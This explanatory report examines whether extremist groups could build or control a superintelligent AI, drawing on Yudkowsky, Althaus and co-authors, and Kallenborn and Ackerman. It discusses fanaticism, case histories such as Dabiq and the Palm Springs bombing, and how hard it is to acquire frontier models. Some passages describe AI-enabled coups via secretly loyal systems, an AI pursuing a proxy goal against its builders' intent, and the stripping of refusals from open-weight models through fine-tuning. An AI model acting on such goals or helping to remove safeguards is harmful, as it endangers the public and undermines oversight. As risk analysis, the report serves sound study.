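# Extremist Groups and Superintelligent AI: Stated Values, Technical Skill and Caution

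## The question and the terms it needs

Since at least 2004, people who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence have asked what would happen if an extremist group built an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He reported that people occasionally asked him, "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?" Al-Qaeda, the jihadist network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, was then the obvious example of a group whose aims most people feared.

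Yudkowsky answered that if the group could not control its AI, the AI would destroy everyone whatever the group believed, just as one built by careless but well-meaning researchers would. If the group could control its AI and was cautious enough to fear that its own beliefs might be mistaken, he thought humanity would not necessarily be lost.

He considered it improbable that a group could control its AI and also have no doubts about its goals, so he passed quickly over this case, which falls between the two answers. Some two decades later, David Althaus and co-authors (2026) argued in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that the very worst futures may come from this case. Much of the disagreement about extremists and AI is therefore about how likely such a group is, and whether skill at controlling an AI tends to come with doubt about one's goals.

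A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Yudkowsky thought the word misleading and preferred "Really Powerful Optimization Process", meaning a system that steers the world towards whatever outcomes score highest by some criterion. Such a system may not share human feelings about those outcomes. Althaus and co-authors point out that, historically, one person or a small group could do only limited harm without controlling a state. A ruler needed soldiers and officials who would go along with him. An obedient superintelligence could replace many of them, so the beliefs of very few people could matter a great deal.

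### Controlling the AI and choosing its goal

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished the technical side of AI alignment from the normative side. Technical alignment is the ability to make an AI reliably pursue the goal its builders chose, whatever that goal is. The normative side concerns the alignment target, which is the goal, person or set of principles that the builders want the AI to serve. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) argues that technique without a chosen goal would be a means without an end.

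Two of Yudkowsky's illustrations can be combined into one story. Suppose a team wants an AI to make human lives go well, and trains it by rewarding it whenever people smile. The AI comes to value the smiles themselves and, once it is powerful enough, fills the solar system with microscopic smiling faces, leaving no room for people. The team's goal was decent, but the AI never acquired it. Now suppose the team succeeds completely at the technical work but chooses its goal badly, telling the AI to protect everyone from pain and distress. The AI does so, and people lose the freedom to do anything that might hurt them. Yudkowsky took this second outcome from *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots overprotect humanity.

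He expected the first failure far more often than the second, because he thought people careless enough to pick a foolish goal are usually careless enough to botch the engineering. This inference is weaker for an extremist group, because people can be careful and still hold a terrible doctrine. The group's goal is a settled commitment, often one its members have studied for years.

The two problems are somewhat related. Gabriel argued that the methods engineers use to build an AI may affect which values they can give it. But solving one problem does not solve the other, and it helps to keep them apart when reading the literature, because "aligned" sounds like praise and often is not. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is now usually called intent alignment. It concerns the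 AI's motives, not its competence or whether the operator's wishes are good. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly believing that the operator prefers them to oranges, is still aligned, and so is an AI that faithfully serves Stalin. Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow because he thought that working out what is right was a less urgent problem and would need different methods. That problem may decide the outcome when the operator is an extremist.

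Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* makes a related distinction between misuse, where human decisions cause the catastrophe, and accident, where an AI acts against its operators' decisions. An extremist group could cause either. If Al-Qaeda programmers lost control of their AI, the resulting catastrophe would count as an accident, even if they had intended to cause harm.

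The operator's present wishes are only one possible target. Gabriel considers six candidates, ranging from literal instructions to moral values, and Althaus and co-authors sort them into three kinds. An AI might do what its user currently wants. It might follow principles that do not depend on any user's wishes, which could come from a written constitution or a theory of ethics, but also from a holy book or *Mein Kampf*. Or it might serve its user's extrapolated volition, which is what the user would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wish to be.

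A later page by Yudkowsky, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains the last idea with an example. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is none, so you bring lemonade because you think the friend would have asked for it had he known. Extending this to moral beliefs is much harder, because one must decide which changes to a person count as improvements. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the procedure to all living people and has the AI act where their extrapolated wishes agree.

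Caution can also be technical or moral. Technical caution means checking for and guarding against the possibility that the AI won't do what its builders want. Moral caution means guarding against the possibility that what they want is wrong. A team could spend years testing whether its AI obeys and never question the orders it gives. Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that nearly everyone who proposed a morality for AI wrote down a few great principles and made no provision for having chosen the wrong ones. He also didn't count a general admission of fallibility as caution. He observed that some people admit they might be mistaken and then carry on exactly as planned, when they should be devising safeguards and ways to recover.

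### Extremism, fanaticism and what they are not

In this report, an extremist group is an organised movement, inside or outside government, that pursues its doctrine by coercion or violence and denies outsiders equal standing. Academic definitions are often narrower. Astrid Bötticher's definition, quoted by Althaus and co-authors, places extremism among anti-establishment movements at the edge of society. Althaus and co-authors prefer the word "fanaticism", partly because they also worry about doctrines that win mainstream support or capture a state. This report's broader definition addresses the same concern, since a movement can still do harm after taking office.

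Ideological fanaticism is a cast of mind, and Althaus and co-authors identify it by three traits held together:

- Absolute certainty about facts and morals. The fanatic has found an authority that cannot err, whether a scripture, a leader or a party. Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, and the Khmer Rouge taught that their organisation could not make mistakes.
- A division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The second category tends to grow. Stalin had Trotskyists killed, though they were fellow communists, and the jihadist group ISIS murdered other Muslims whom it judged insufficiently pious.
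- Willingness to use any means, including extreme violence, because the stakes seem to justify them.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a person may have one without the others. Althaus and co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi views as probabilities and so could still change his mind. Someone who is certain and hateful but will not use violence is also less dangerous than someone with all three traits. Certainty matters particularly for AI, because moral caution requires some doubt about one's own goals. A complete fanatic has none, so any extremist with such caution is not one. Real movements also contain plenty of people who are not complete fanatics for other reasons, such as careerists and frightened conformists.

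In the online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a doctoral student in sociology objected to the definition, arguing that danger also comes from ideologies that are presented as neutral and rational. The student's example was Indonesia, where anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. Althaus replied that a fanatical anti-communism had largely driven these killings and that liberal principles condemn them. Another reader thought this too convenient, since Marxists excuse communist atrocities in much the same way. The objection is strong against anyone who treats fanaticism as a property of other people's ideologies, but weaker against a test of conduct, because officials of a democracy who adopt the three traits in a foreign war also meet it.

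The same test separates extremist groups from the faiths and political traditions they claim to represent. Al-Qaeda does not speak for Islam, and Althaus and co-authors stress that the vast majority of the world's two billion Muslims are peaceful. Yudkowsky's sketch blurs this distinction by moving between al-Qaeda's programme and the triumph of Islam as though they were one goal. Extremist groups also need not be religious, since Nazism and Stalinism each found an infallible authority and an enemy to destroy without relying on a god.

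Fanaticism is easy to confuse with several related ideas, including terrorism. Terrorism is a tactic, roughly the use of violence against civilians to frighten a wider public for a political end. People who are not fanatics have used it, and a fanatical group with a superintelligence might not need it, because the group could overpower a government instead of frightening it.

Althaus and co-authors use "malevolence" to describe personalities with marked narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but served no ideology, whereas many fanatics are willing to die for a cause and think of themselves as good. Leaders of movements are often both malevolent and fanatical, and Althaus and co-authors place Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot in both categories.

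Totalitarianism is a political system in which a single leader or party rules and tries to control belief and abolish private life. Fanatics tend to build such systems when they can, but their convictions usually come first. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he had a state. By one rough count, fanatical actors caused 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, and totalitarian regimes account for 138 million of these. Many of the classifications behind this count are uncertain, but even a generous margin of error would leave a large overlap between fanaticism and totalitarianism. The other 36 million deaths are one reason to treat fanaticism separately from totalitarianism. The other reason is that AI might let fanatics do enormous harm without first building a totalitarian state.

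A person can have strong moral convictions without having any of the three traits. Althaus and co-authors give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time, but who remained open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence. Without this distinction, any reformer with firm beliefs would look too dangerous to put in charge of a powerful AI.

### The range of groups

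Yudkowsky's questioners had a terrorist network in mind. Martin's wider list of actors who might develop or acquire dangerous AI includes AI laboratories, governments, corporations, hackers and terrorists. An extremist group could take any of five forms, which differ greatly in the resources they start with.

The smallest extremist group is a cell of a few people, or even one. Such a group has little money and few specialists, and historically it could not have held power over a country, even briefly. A wealthy sect has more of both. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday movement that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, drew on Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas as well as conspiracy theories. It tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity.

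A movement that holds territory can tax, conscript and seize equipment. ISIS, which ruled parts of Iraq and Syria in the 2010s, attracted tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries and captured American-supplied weapons from the Iraqi army. A regime can do all this and also has diplomats, universities and a legal claim to obedience. In February 2026, Althaus and co-authors counted three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban. Together these states had about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. The authors acknowledge that reasonable observers will dispute the list, but the figures suggest that the most plainly fanatical governments are much weaker than the countries that lead in AI.

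The last form is a faction inside an AI company or a powerful state. It may have no public name or territory, and its members may hold ordinary jobs. Althaus and co-authors draw on work about AI-enabled coups by Forethought, a research organisation, which describes how a small group might gain exclusive access to a powerful system or make it secretly loyal to particular people. Ambition alone could motivate such a group. If its members were ideologues, the poverty of the world's fanatical regimes would offer little reassurance, because the faction would already be working with technology that a cell or a sect would have to obtain from outside.

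## What a group's stated values reveal about what it would do

Some extremist groups publish their aims at length, while a faction inside an AI company might never write its aims down. Even a published programme can mislead, because a group's values can mean three things. Its professed goals are the ones it states in texts and speeches. Its working goals guide its conduct, and outsiders have to infer them from where the group sends its people and money. Its reflective goals are the ones its members would keep if they knew more and thought longer.

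An AI could end up serving a group's professed, working or reflective goals. An AI trained to follow a movement's manifesto or scripture would pursue the professed goals as it understood the text. An intent-aligned AI would pursue the working goals of whoever gave it orders. An AI directed at the group's extrapolated volition would try to work out the reflective goals, which nobody can learn from a manifesto. Most of the evidence about extremists concerns how well their professed goals predict their conduct.

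### How professed goals and conduct come apart

Groups write propaganda to win recruits and frighten enemies, so they have reasons to exaggerate some aims and hide others. Their recruits may not share those aims. In *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) mention family obligation, romance and thrill-seeking among the reasons people join violent groups. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes many followers of fanatical movements as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

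Some people join a group for their careers. The Chinese Communist Party has more than 100 million members, but a 2023 analysis by Pew, an American polling organisation, found that 40% of them believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. Althaus and co-authors guess that between 5% and 25% of the members are true believers. But people who join out of opportunism can later become believers. Some Nazi party members may have started with fairly moderate antisemitism, found that harsher views advanced their careers and that dissent was deadly, and gradually come to believe what they were saying.

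Expressed sympathy is an even weaker guide to violence than membership. *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, an online analysis of terrorist attack rates, reports that in 2007 about 566,000 people in Northern Ireland had some sympathy with republican violence, and about 94,000 had a lot. Between 2010 and 2019 republicans carried out roughly 25 attacks a year there. The dates don't match, and sympathy is easier to express than to act on, but the gap is enormous. It is also a reason to be wary of the estimate by Althaus and co-authors that 500 million to a billion people worldwide are ideological fanatics. They derived it mostly from surveys, many of them ten to twenty years old, and they acknowledge that respondents may overstate their support for violence or conceal it.

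A superintelligence would change whose goals matter. Careerists and doubters can keep a movement that relies on its members from fully acting on its doctrine, but once an AI had replaced them, their opinions would tell us little about what the movement would do. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a related protection that exists today. They think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But a lone individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group's members usually need to share the motive, which few ideologies could get them to do. This protection would largely disappear if one person could direct an AI to do the work of many.

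### What a group would do with unlimited power

Most extremist groups have never had the means to carry out their programmes in full, so it is easy to overlook how much those programmes differ. The differences become clearer if we imagine each group with an AI that could achieve whatever the group asked for.

Some groups have a limited political demand, such as independence for a region or the withdrawal of a foreign army. Republicans in Northern Ireland, for example, want it to join the Republic of Ireland. If such a group got what it asked for and nothing else, most of the world would change little.

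Other groups want to rule everyone. ISIS's magazine described a series of conquests leading to Constantinople and then Rome, and the Nazis promised a Thousand-Year Reich. If such a group won, humanity would survive but live under its doctrine, and the people whom the doctrine condemned might be wiped out.

A smaller number of groups want to destroy the present world so that a better one can replace it. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this cathartic utopianism. Their examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the American far-right group the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, and Heaven's Gate, a sect that combined religion with a belief in UFOs. Some believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others accept that all physical life will end but expect something immortal to remain. Believers are dangerous when they think they must start the catastrophe themselves, but many are harmless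 because they are content to prepare for one they expect God or some other outside force to bring about.

Finally, a group might want to end humanity, or all life, and put nothing in its place. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify two ideologies that could lead to this goal. One is extreme environmentalism, which holds that humanity must disappear so that other species can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front, for example, called humankind a "virus" in its manifesto. The other is strong negative utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being, and negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. In the strong version, nothing outweighs suffering, and since the dead do not suffer, a quick end to all life would seem the best possible outcome. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart called a person who acts on this reasoning "the benevolent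 world-exploder". Many philosophers reject the view, and a person can hold it as a theory without wishing to hurt anyone.

A group's ideological label is not enough to tell which of these outcomes the group wants. Extreme environmentalists alone have wanted several of them. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation but not the human species. A radical group called RISE planned to kill almost everyone and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries.

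Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that RISE needed a habitable planet, so it would have avoided any method that ruined the Earth. Similarly, a group that wanted to leave survivors, or forests, would need an AI it could control quite precisely. A group that wanted everyone dead might accept an AI it couldn't control, so the prospect of an accident would deter it less.

### The Palm Springs bombing

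As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any non-state actor openly adopt strong negative utilitarianism as its platform. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. He left behind a website and an audio recording in which he said he hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life".

Researchers disagree somewhat about what to call the bomber's beliefs. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, starts from anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong because it adds to the world's suffering. Pro-mortalism goes further and holds that ceasing to exist is desirable, though by Pozzoli's account it opposes harming others. Efilism holds that exterminating all conscious organisms is morally desirable. The bomber used "pro-mortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably, and Pozzoli classes him as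 an efilist. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, instead treats pro-mortalism as the more extreme position, whose supporters want sentient beings to die sooner, voluntarily or not. The US Department of Justice attributed the attack to a mixture of pro-mortalism, anti-natalism and opposition to "pro-life" ideology.

Whichever of these labels is used, the bomber comes close to the case that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet found. His moral reason for ending life was to end suffering. This distinguishes him from a nihilist, although the FBI spoke of his "nihilistic ideations". A nihilist denies that anything has moral value, whereas an efilist, as Baumgartner explains, believes in a moral duty to eliminate sentient life. The difference would matter to an AI's operator, because such a duty supplies a definite goal for the AI to pursue.

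The case is weaker evidence that an organised group would adopt such a platform, because the bomber acted with at most one alleged accomplice. The two had met in online anti-natalist forums and bonded over the belief that people should not exist, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). The alleged accomplice died in federal custody weeks after prosecutors charged him, as SAN's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reported, so no trial tested the accusation.

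Nobody had previously connected efilism with a terrorist attack. Efilists are a small online community, and not all of them regard themselves as violent. Before Reddit banned their forum, its moderators prohibited violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects they did so partly to satisfy the site's rules. He found that several prominent efilists had justified, minimised or openly advocated violence. The philosopher David Benatar, whose work made anti-natalism well known, firmly rejects any connection with the movement's more fascist elements.

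The bombing also shows how much a stated goal can differ from the goal that guides an attack. Destroying a clinic could do almost nothing to end life on Earth, and the bomber evidently knew this. He chose the clinic as a symbol and said that he wanted "to get people's attention". He tried to broadcast the attack, prepared answers to questions he expected from the public, and claimed an earlier mass murderer as a predecessor. Pozzoli interprets much of this as an attempt to look credible as a terrorist by copying others. The wish for notoriety may therefore have moved him more than the philosophy did. His willingness to die suggests some sincerity, but people die for notoriety too. We don't know what he would have done with the power to end all life, and it would be reckless to assume that he would have hesitated.

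### Manifestos, prophecies and moderation in office

*Mein Kampf* is the usual example of a programme that the world should have taken literally. It appeared eight years before Hitler took power, and Althaus and co-authors find all three fanatical traits in it, including open advocacy of violence. They see the same pattern in Mao and in Lenin, who called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906.

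These examples all come from people who later ruled and killed on a vast scale, so they cannot show how well a manifesto predicts conduct. Many people who wrote violent tracts never governed anything, and few people now read their work. A fair test would also need cases in which a writer took power and behaved better than the text suggested. Still, the examples show that violent language is sometimes meant.

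ISIS's fight for Dabiq is a more detailed test, because the group had a doctrinal reason to fight there but no strategic one. Dabiq is a small village in northern Syria where, according to a prophecy attributed to Muhammad, Muslims will defeat "Rome" before the Day of Judgment, either there or at nearby al-A'maq. A leader in the Syrian opposition said that Dabiq had no military importance, but ISIS fought ferociously for it in the summer of 2014, according to Brookings' *ISIS fantasies of an apocalyptic showdown in northern Syria*. Its fighters took the village from other Sunni rebels, killing forty of them, and then repelled an attempt to retake it. When the United States assembled a coalition against ISIS, the group's supporters counted the members and waited for the total to reach eighty, the number in another prophecy.

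As airstrikes wore ISIS down in 2015, its magazine suggested that the great battle might come later. Turkish-backed rebels captured Dabiq in October 2016. The Counter Extremism Project's *Losing Dabiq* describes ten days in which ISIS tried to hold the town, while *Apocalypse delayed* (McCants, 2016) describes a final battle that lasted hours, with little resistance from ISIS. The two accounts may cover different parts of the campaign, but a few hours of fighting is hard to reconcile with a belief that the fate of the world was at stake. By then ISIS's followers were saying that this could not be the promised battle, because the Mahdi, a messianic figure, had not appeared and eighty nations had not arrived.

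Althaus and co-authors cite Dabiq as a place where fanatics wasted resources for the sake of prophecy. That description fits ISIS's conduct in 2014 better than in 2016. ISIS had also paid little attention to the prophecy until it began taking territory nearby, which suggests that convenience played some part from the start. According to McCants, the leaders may have used the prophecy cynically, or they may have believed it and reinterpreted it as circumstances changed, as other apocalyptic groups have done. He thought only senior defectors or internal documents could settle the matter. A year later, in *The Failure of Prophecy and The Future of ISIS*, Dawson (2017) knew of few other scholars who had linked the group's faith to the question of what happens when its prophecies fail.

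The second explanation is more worrying when it comes to AI. If ISIS's leaders sincerely believed in the final battle and postponed it only because they were weak, their goal had not changed, and a superintelligence would remove the weakness. Observers who had watched the group back down at Dabiq might wrongly conclude that it had never meant what it said.

Movements can also moderate after they take power, and China is the main example in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. After Mao, the Communist Party replaced his ideological campaigns with pragmatic, technocratic government, and a very large number of people escaped poverty under it. The party kept much of its official language, and Mao's face is still on the banknotes. Someone who judged the party by its professed values would have missed one of the most important political changes of the twentieth century. Religions change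 in a similar way. The average Christian is much less fanatical now than during the Spanish Inquisition, though the scriptures are the same.

China's example is only limited reassurance, however. The party moderated only after Mao had died and his policies had killed tens of millions of people, and it remains authoritarian. A ruler with a superintelligence might live much longer than Mao did, or leave behind an AI that kept enforcing his instructions. Some movements do not moderate at all. Since returning to power in Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban have severely oppressed women and tortured and killed former officials.

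This evidence suggests that a group's stated values predict its enemies and ultimate aims better than its timing or tactics. Stated values are most reliable when leaders repeat them for years despite some harm to themselves, and least reliable when a movement has outlived the leaders who shaped its doctrine.

### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities since 1800

Althaus and co-authors also worked backwards from mass killings to the beliefs behind them. They concluded that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. These include the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to cleanse China of "demons", and the mass killings under Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold's rule of the Congo mainly to greed.

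They ranked atrocities by deaths and counted only intentional mass killing, leaving out accidental famines and pandemics. They reasoned that intentional killing reveals what people want for its own sake, and that such wants will matter more as technology gives people greater control over the world. They found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68%. They judged fanaticism to be at least among the few most important causes of each of the eight.

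The authors, who are not historians, acknowledge that this method required a lot of judgement. They split the Second World War into three entries. They included the famine in Ukraine under Stalin because they thought he had deliberately made it worse, but excluded about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward, which they considered the unintended result of delusional agricultural policies. They also excluded 25 to 30 million deaths from famine in British India. For three nineteenth-century atrocities, they had to include deaths from disease and starvation because the records do not separate these from direct killings. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have made the list, reducing the count from eight to seven.

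None of these choices seems likely to overturn the broad finding. Even if the Second World War is counted as a single entry, the war and the atrocities of Stalin, Mao and the Taiping together account for well over half the deaths in the ten worst cases.

In an online discussion, one reader objected that Althaus's method was circular because he had selected intentional killings and then found fanatical intentions. Althaus replied that people can also kill deliberately for land, money or personal glory, and that two of the ten cases did not meet the test for fanaticism. This answers the objection, though it would be more reassuring if historians who did not know the hypothesis had classified the cases.

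Another reader brought up the Mongols, who killed on an immense scale while tolerating many religions. He thought they simply wanted an empire. In his view, ideology has little influence, and just as many people would be killed without it. He saw the real danger as an imbalance of power, as when European colonisers met peoples with much weaker weapons. Althaus answered that the values of the powerful must matter too, because the United States had enormous military superiority from about 1990 to 2015, a period with relatively few wars between states. He also argued that a pure conqueror would be more willing to compromise than a fanatic and would have no reason to torture people forever.

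Both may be right. An extremist group with a superintelligence would combine a hostile doctrine with an extreme imbalance of power. The Mongol example shows that a group isn't necessarily safe just because it has no fanatical doctrine.

A third reader asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical, and preferred making all decision-makers accountable to the people their decisions affect. Someone else pointed out that concern for the very long-term future could produce fanatics if people concluded that an almost infinite future good justified any means today. Althaus and co-authors agree that their own community's ideas carry some risk of this kind.

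A more basic limitation is that the data do not show how often fanatics commit atrocities, which someone would need to know to predict what a new group will do. They show only how often fanaticism lay behind the worst atrocities. Most fanatics have never been in a position to kill on this scale, and the history of those who were is short.

### Whether a group would stop once satisfied

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an online discussion post, argues that most terrorists kill because they want some political change, and that if they controlled a very powerful AI, they could make the change and would then have no further reason to harm anyone. The author worried much more about people like mass shooters and serial killers, who might value hurting others for its own sake, in which case no concession would satisfy them.

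The distinction between harm as a means and harm as an end is useful. Althaus used it when a reader asked why fanatical hatred should worry anyone more than a love of untouched nature, given how much wild animals suffer. He replied that people who love nature do not want the suffering, and many might accept its removal if the ecosystems remained, while someone who wants the suffering itself could not.

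But the hopeful claim requires the demand to be both sincere and limited. ISIS first wanted to "purify" Dabiq of other Sunni rebels, and then it wanted Constantinople. Even a modest demand may need permanent enforcement. Suppose a separatist group uses a superintelligence to win independence for its region. Its opponents, some with AIs of their own, will want to reverse this, and the group may decide that its new state can never be safe while anyone else has comparable power. It could then end up ruling far more territory than it wanted. A group that has some trust in its neighbours might accept a treaty, but fanatics tend to see compromise as betrayal.

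Readers also disputed the claim about mass shooters. One cited a US Department of Justice study and said that almost no mass shooters have an abstract wish to maximise suffering. They typically have a violent and traumatic background, a recent crisis and easy access to guns. Another argued that anyone who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would already have better options than a shooting, and that such people do not seem to exist. The post's author agreed about typical shooters, but replied that among eight billion people a single exception might be enough.

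The post also leaves out people who value harm because of a doctrine. Althaus and co-authors think that sadists and other malevolent individuals are mostly selfish and opportunistic, so one could perhaps buy them off. A fanatic who believes that the wicked deserve endless torment would see the same offer as a bribe to abandon justice. He might belong to a movement with an ordinary-sounding political programme. An observer who sorted extremists into terrorists with demands and sadists without them would then probably put him with the terrorists, the safer category.

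A group can be dangerous even if its goal has a natural stopping point. Efilists take no pleasure in pain, at least in theory, but their goal would be complete only when every sentient creature was dead.

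## Whether an extremist group could build or obtain advanced AI

Several groups have wanted to remake or end the world without coming close to doing it. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence. An extremist group that wanted one could try to train its own, alter a published model, steal a model or rely on an insider. It could also take over a company or state that already had the means.

### Training a frontier model

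Nobody knows yet what training a superintelligence would require, so it is unclear how hard it would be. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that terrorists will struggle to build one if it takes an enormous data centre or exceptional programming skill, but might manage if it takes only a laptop and a connection to the cloud. The companies that build today's most capable models plainly expect to need enormous data centres.

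In late 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that its computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In August, when the site was about three-quarters of its later size, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated its cost at $35.8 billion and projected $58 billion by early 2027. Epoch AI works mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If the August cost estimate were too high by the same factor, Colossus 2 would still have cost more than $25 billion.

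A company need not devote a whole data centre to one training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of the run that produced GPT-4 in 2023. But the final run is only the last step in developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with just under a tenth going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that the company never released.

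Companies that follow the leading developers can spend much less. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on the same kind of computing over twelve months. A follower can read the leaders' publications, study how their models behave and train on what those models write. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower avoid some dead ends. It is unclear how much money this saves. A company that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its money on final training runs. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's, 12.3%, was close to it.

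A very rich sect might be able to afford $141 million, but finding suppliers and staff would be harder. MiniMax rents its computing from cloud providers, hires openly and sells its shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. An extremist group would have to hide its purpose from firms that would cut it off if they knew, and recruit specialists who could earn a great deal elsewhere. If it succeeded, its model would probably trail the frontier, as models from developers trying to catch up usually do.

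Large, lawful organisations also find it hard to catch up. Huawei, one of China's biggest technology companies, has an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that runs on its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. One site is a poor measure of what China as a whole can do, but a sect or militia would start without Huawei's engineers, chips or government support.

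A project of this size would also be difficult to hide. Epoch can often infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, and intelligence agencies presumably have better ones. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, but a group using one would have less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2.

### Cheaper AI and a moving frontier

The price of AI is falling so fast that these barriers can look temporary. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents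 a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall by closer to 5-fold a year.

This calculation assumes a fixed score, but the leading AI systems keep improving. The companies that build them use cheaper computing to attempt harder things, and they also spend more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

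Suppose that the cost of building a model of fixed ability falls 13-fold a year. The true rate may be quite different, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using models, not of building them. If the leading company spends *R* times as much as a poorer group, the group must wait ln *R* / ln 13 years before it can afford what the company has now. A group with a thousandth of the company's budget would wait about 2.7 years. If the company's budget also quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on computing roughly has, while the group's stays the same, the wait grows by about half a year each year, even though the group's own AI improves enormously.

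Whether an older model is enough depends on what the group wants to do. A group that hoped to overpower governments would need an advantage over their AIs, which a model several years old would not provide. Other kinds of harm are much harder to defend against than to cause, so a model needs only to reach some fixed level of ability to enable them. Falling prices will eventually bring any such level within reach of small groups. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a similar process in biotechnology, where each generation of tools reduces the education and experience needed for a given experiment.

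Falling prices may make AI look easier to use than it is. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work also involves failed attempts, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. This would be a bigger problem for a group with few specialists than for a large company, because the group would have hardly anyone who could judge the AI's work.

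### Altering an open-weight model

A group can get a model without waiting for prices to fall if someone gives one away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail the best closed ones, which people can use but not download. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

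On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tailor a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning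 to, so the private tests may better indicate how a model would handle unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing AI is probably longer than any of these figures.

Using an open-weight model is the easiest of the routes. Running a large one takes specialised servers, which a group could rent or buy. Altering one takes some engineering skill but far less computing than training a model from scratch. Developers teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training, and the developer can't recall the copies. Even a small cell with one competent engineer could attempt this today.

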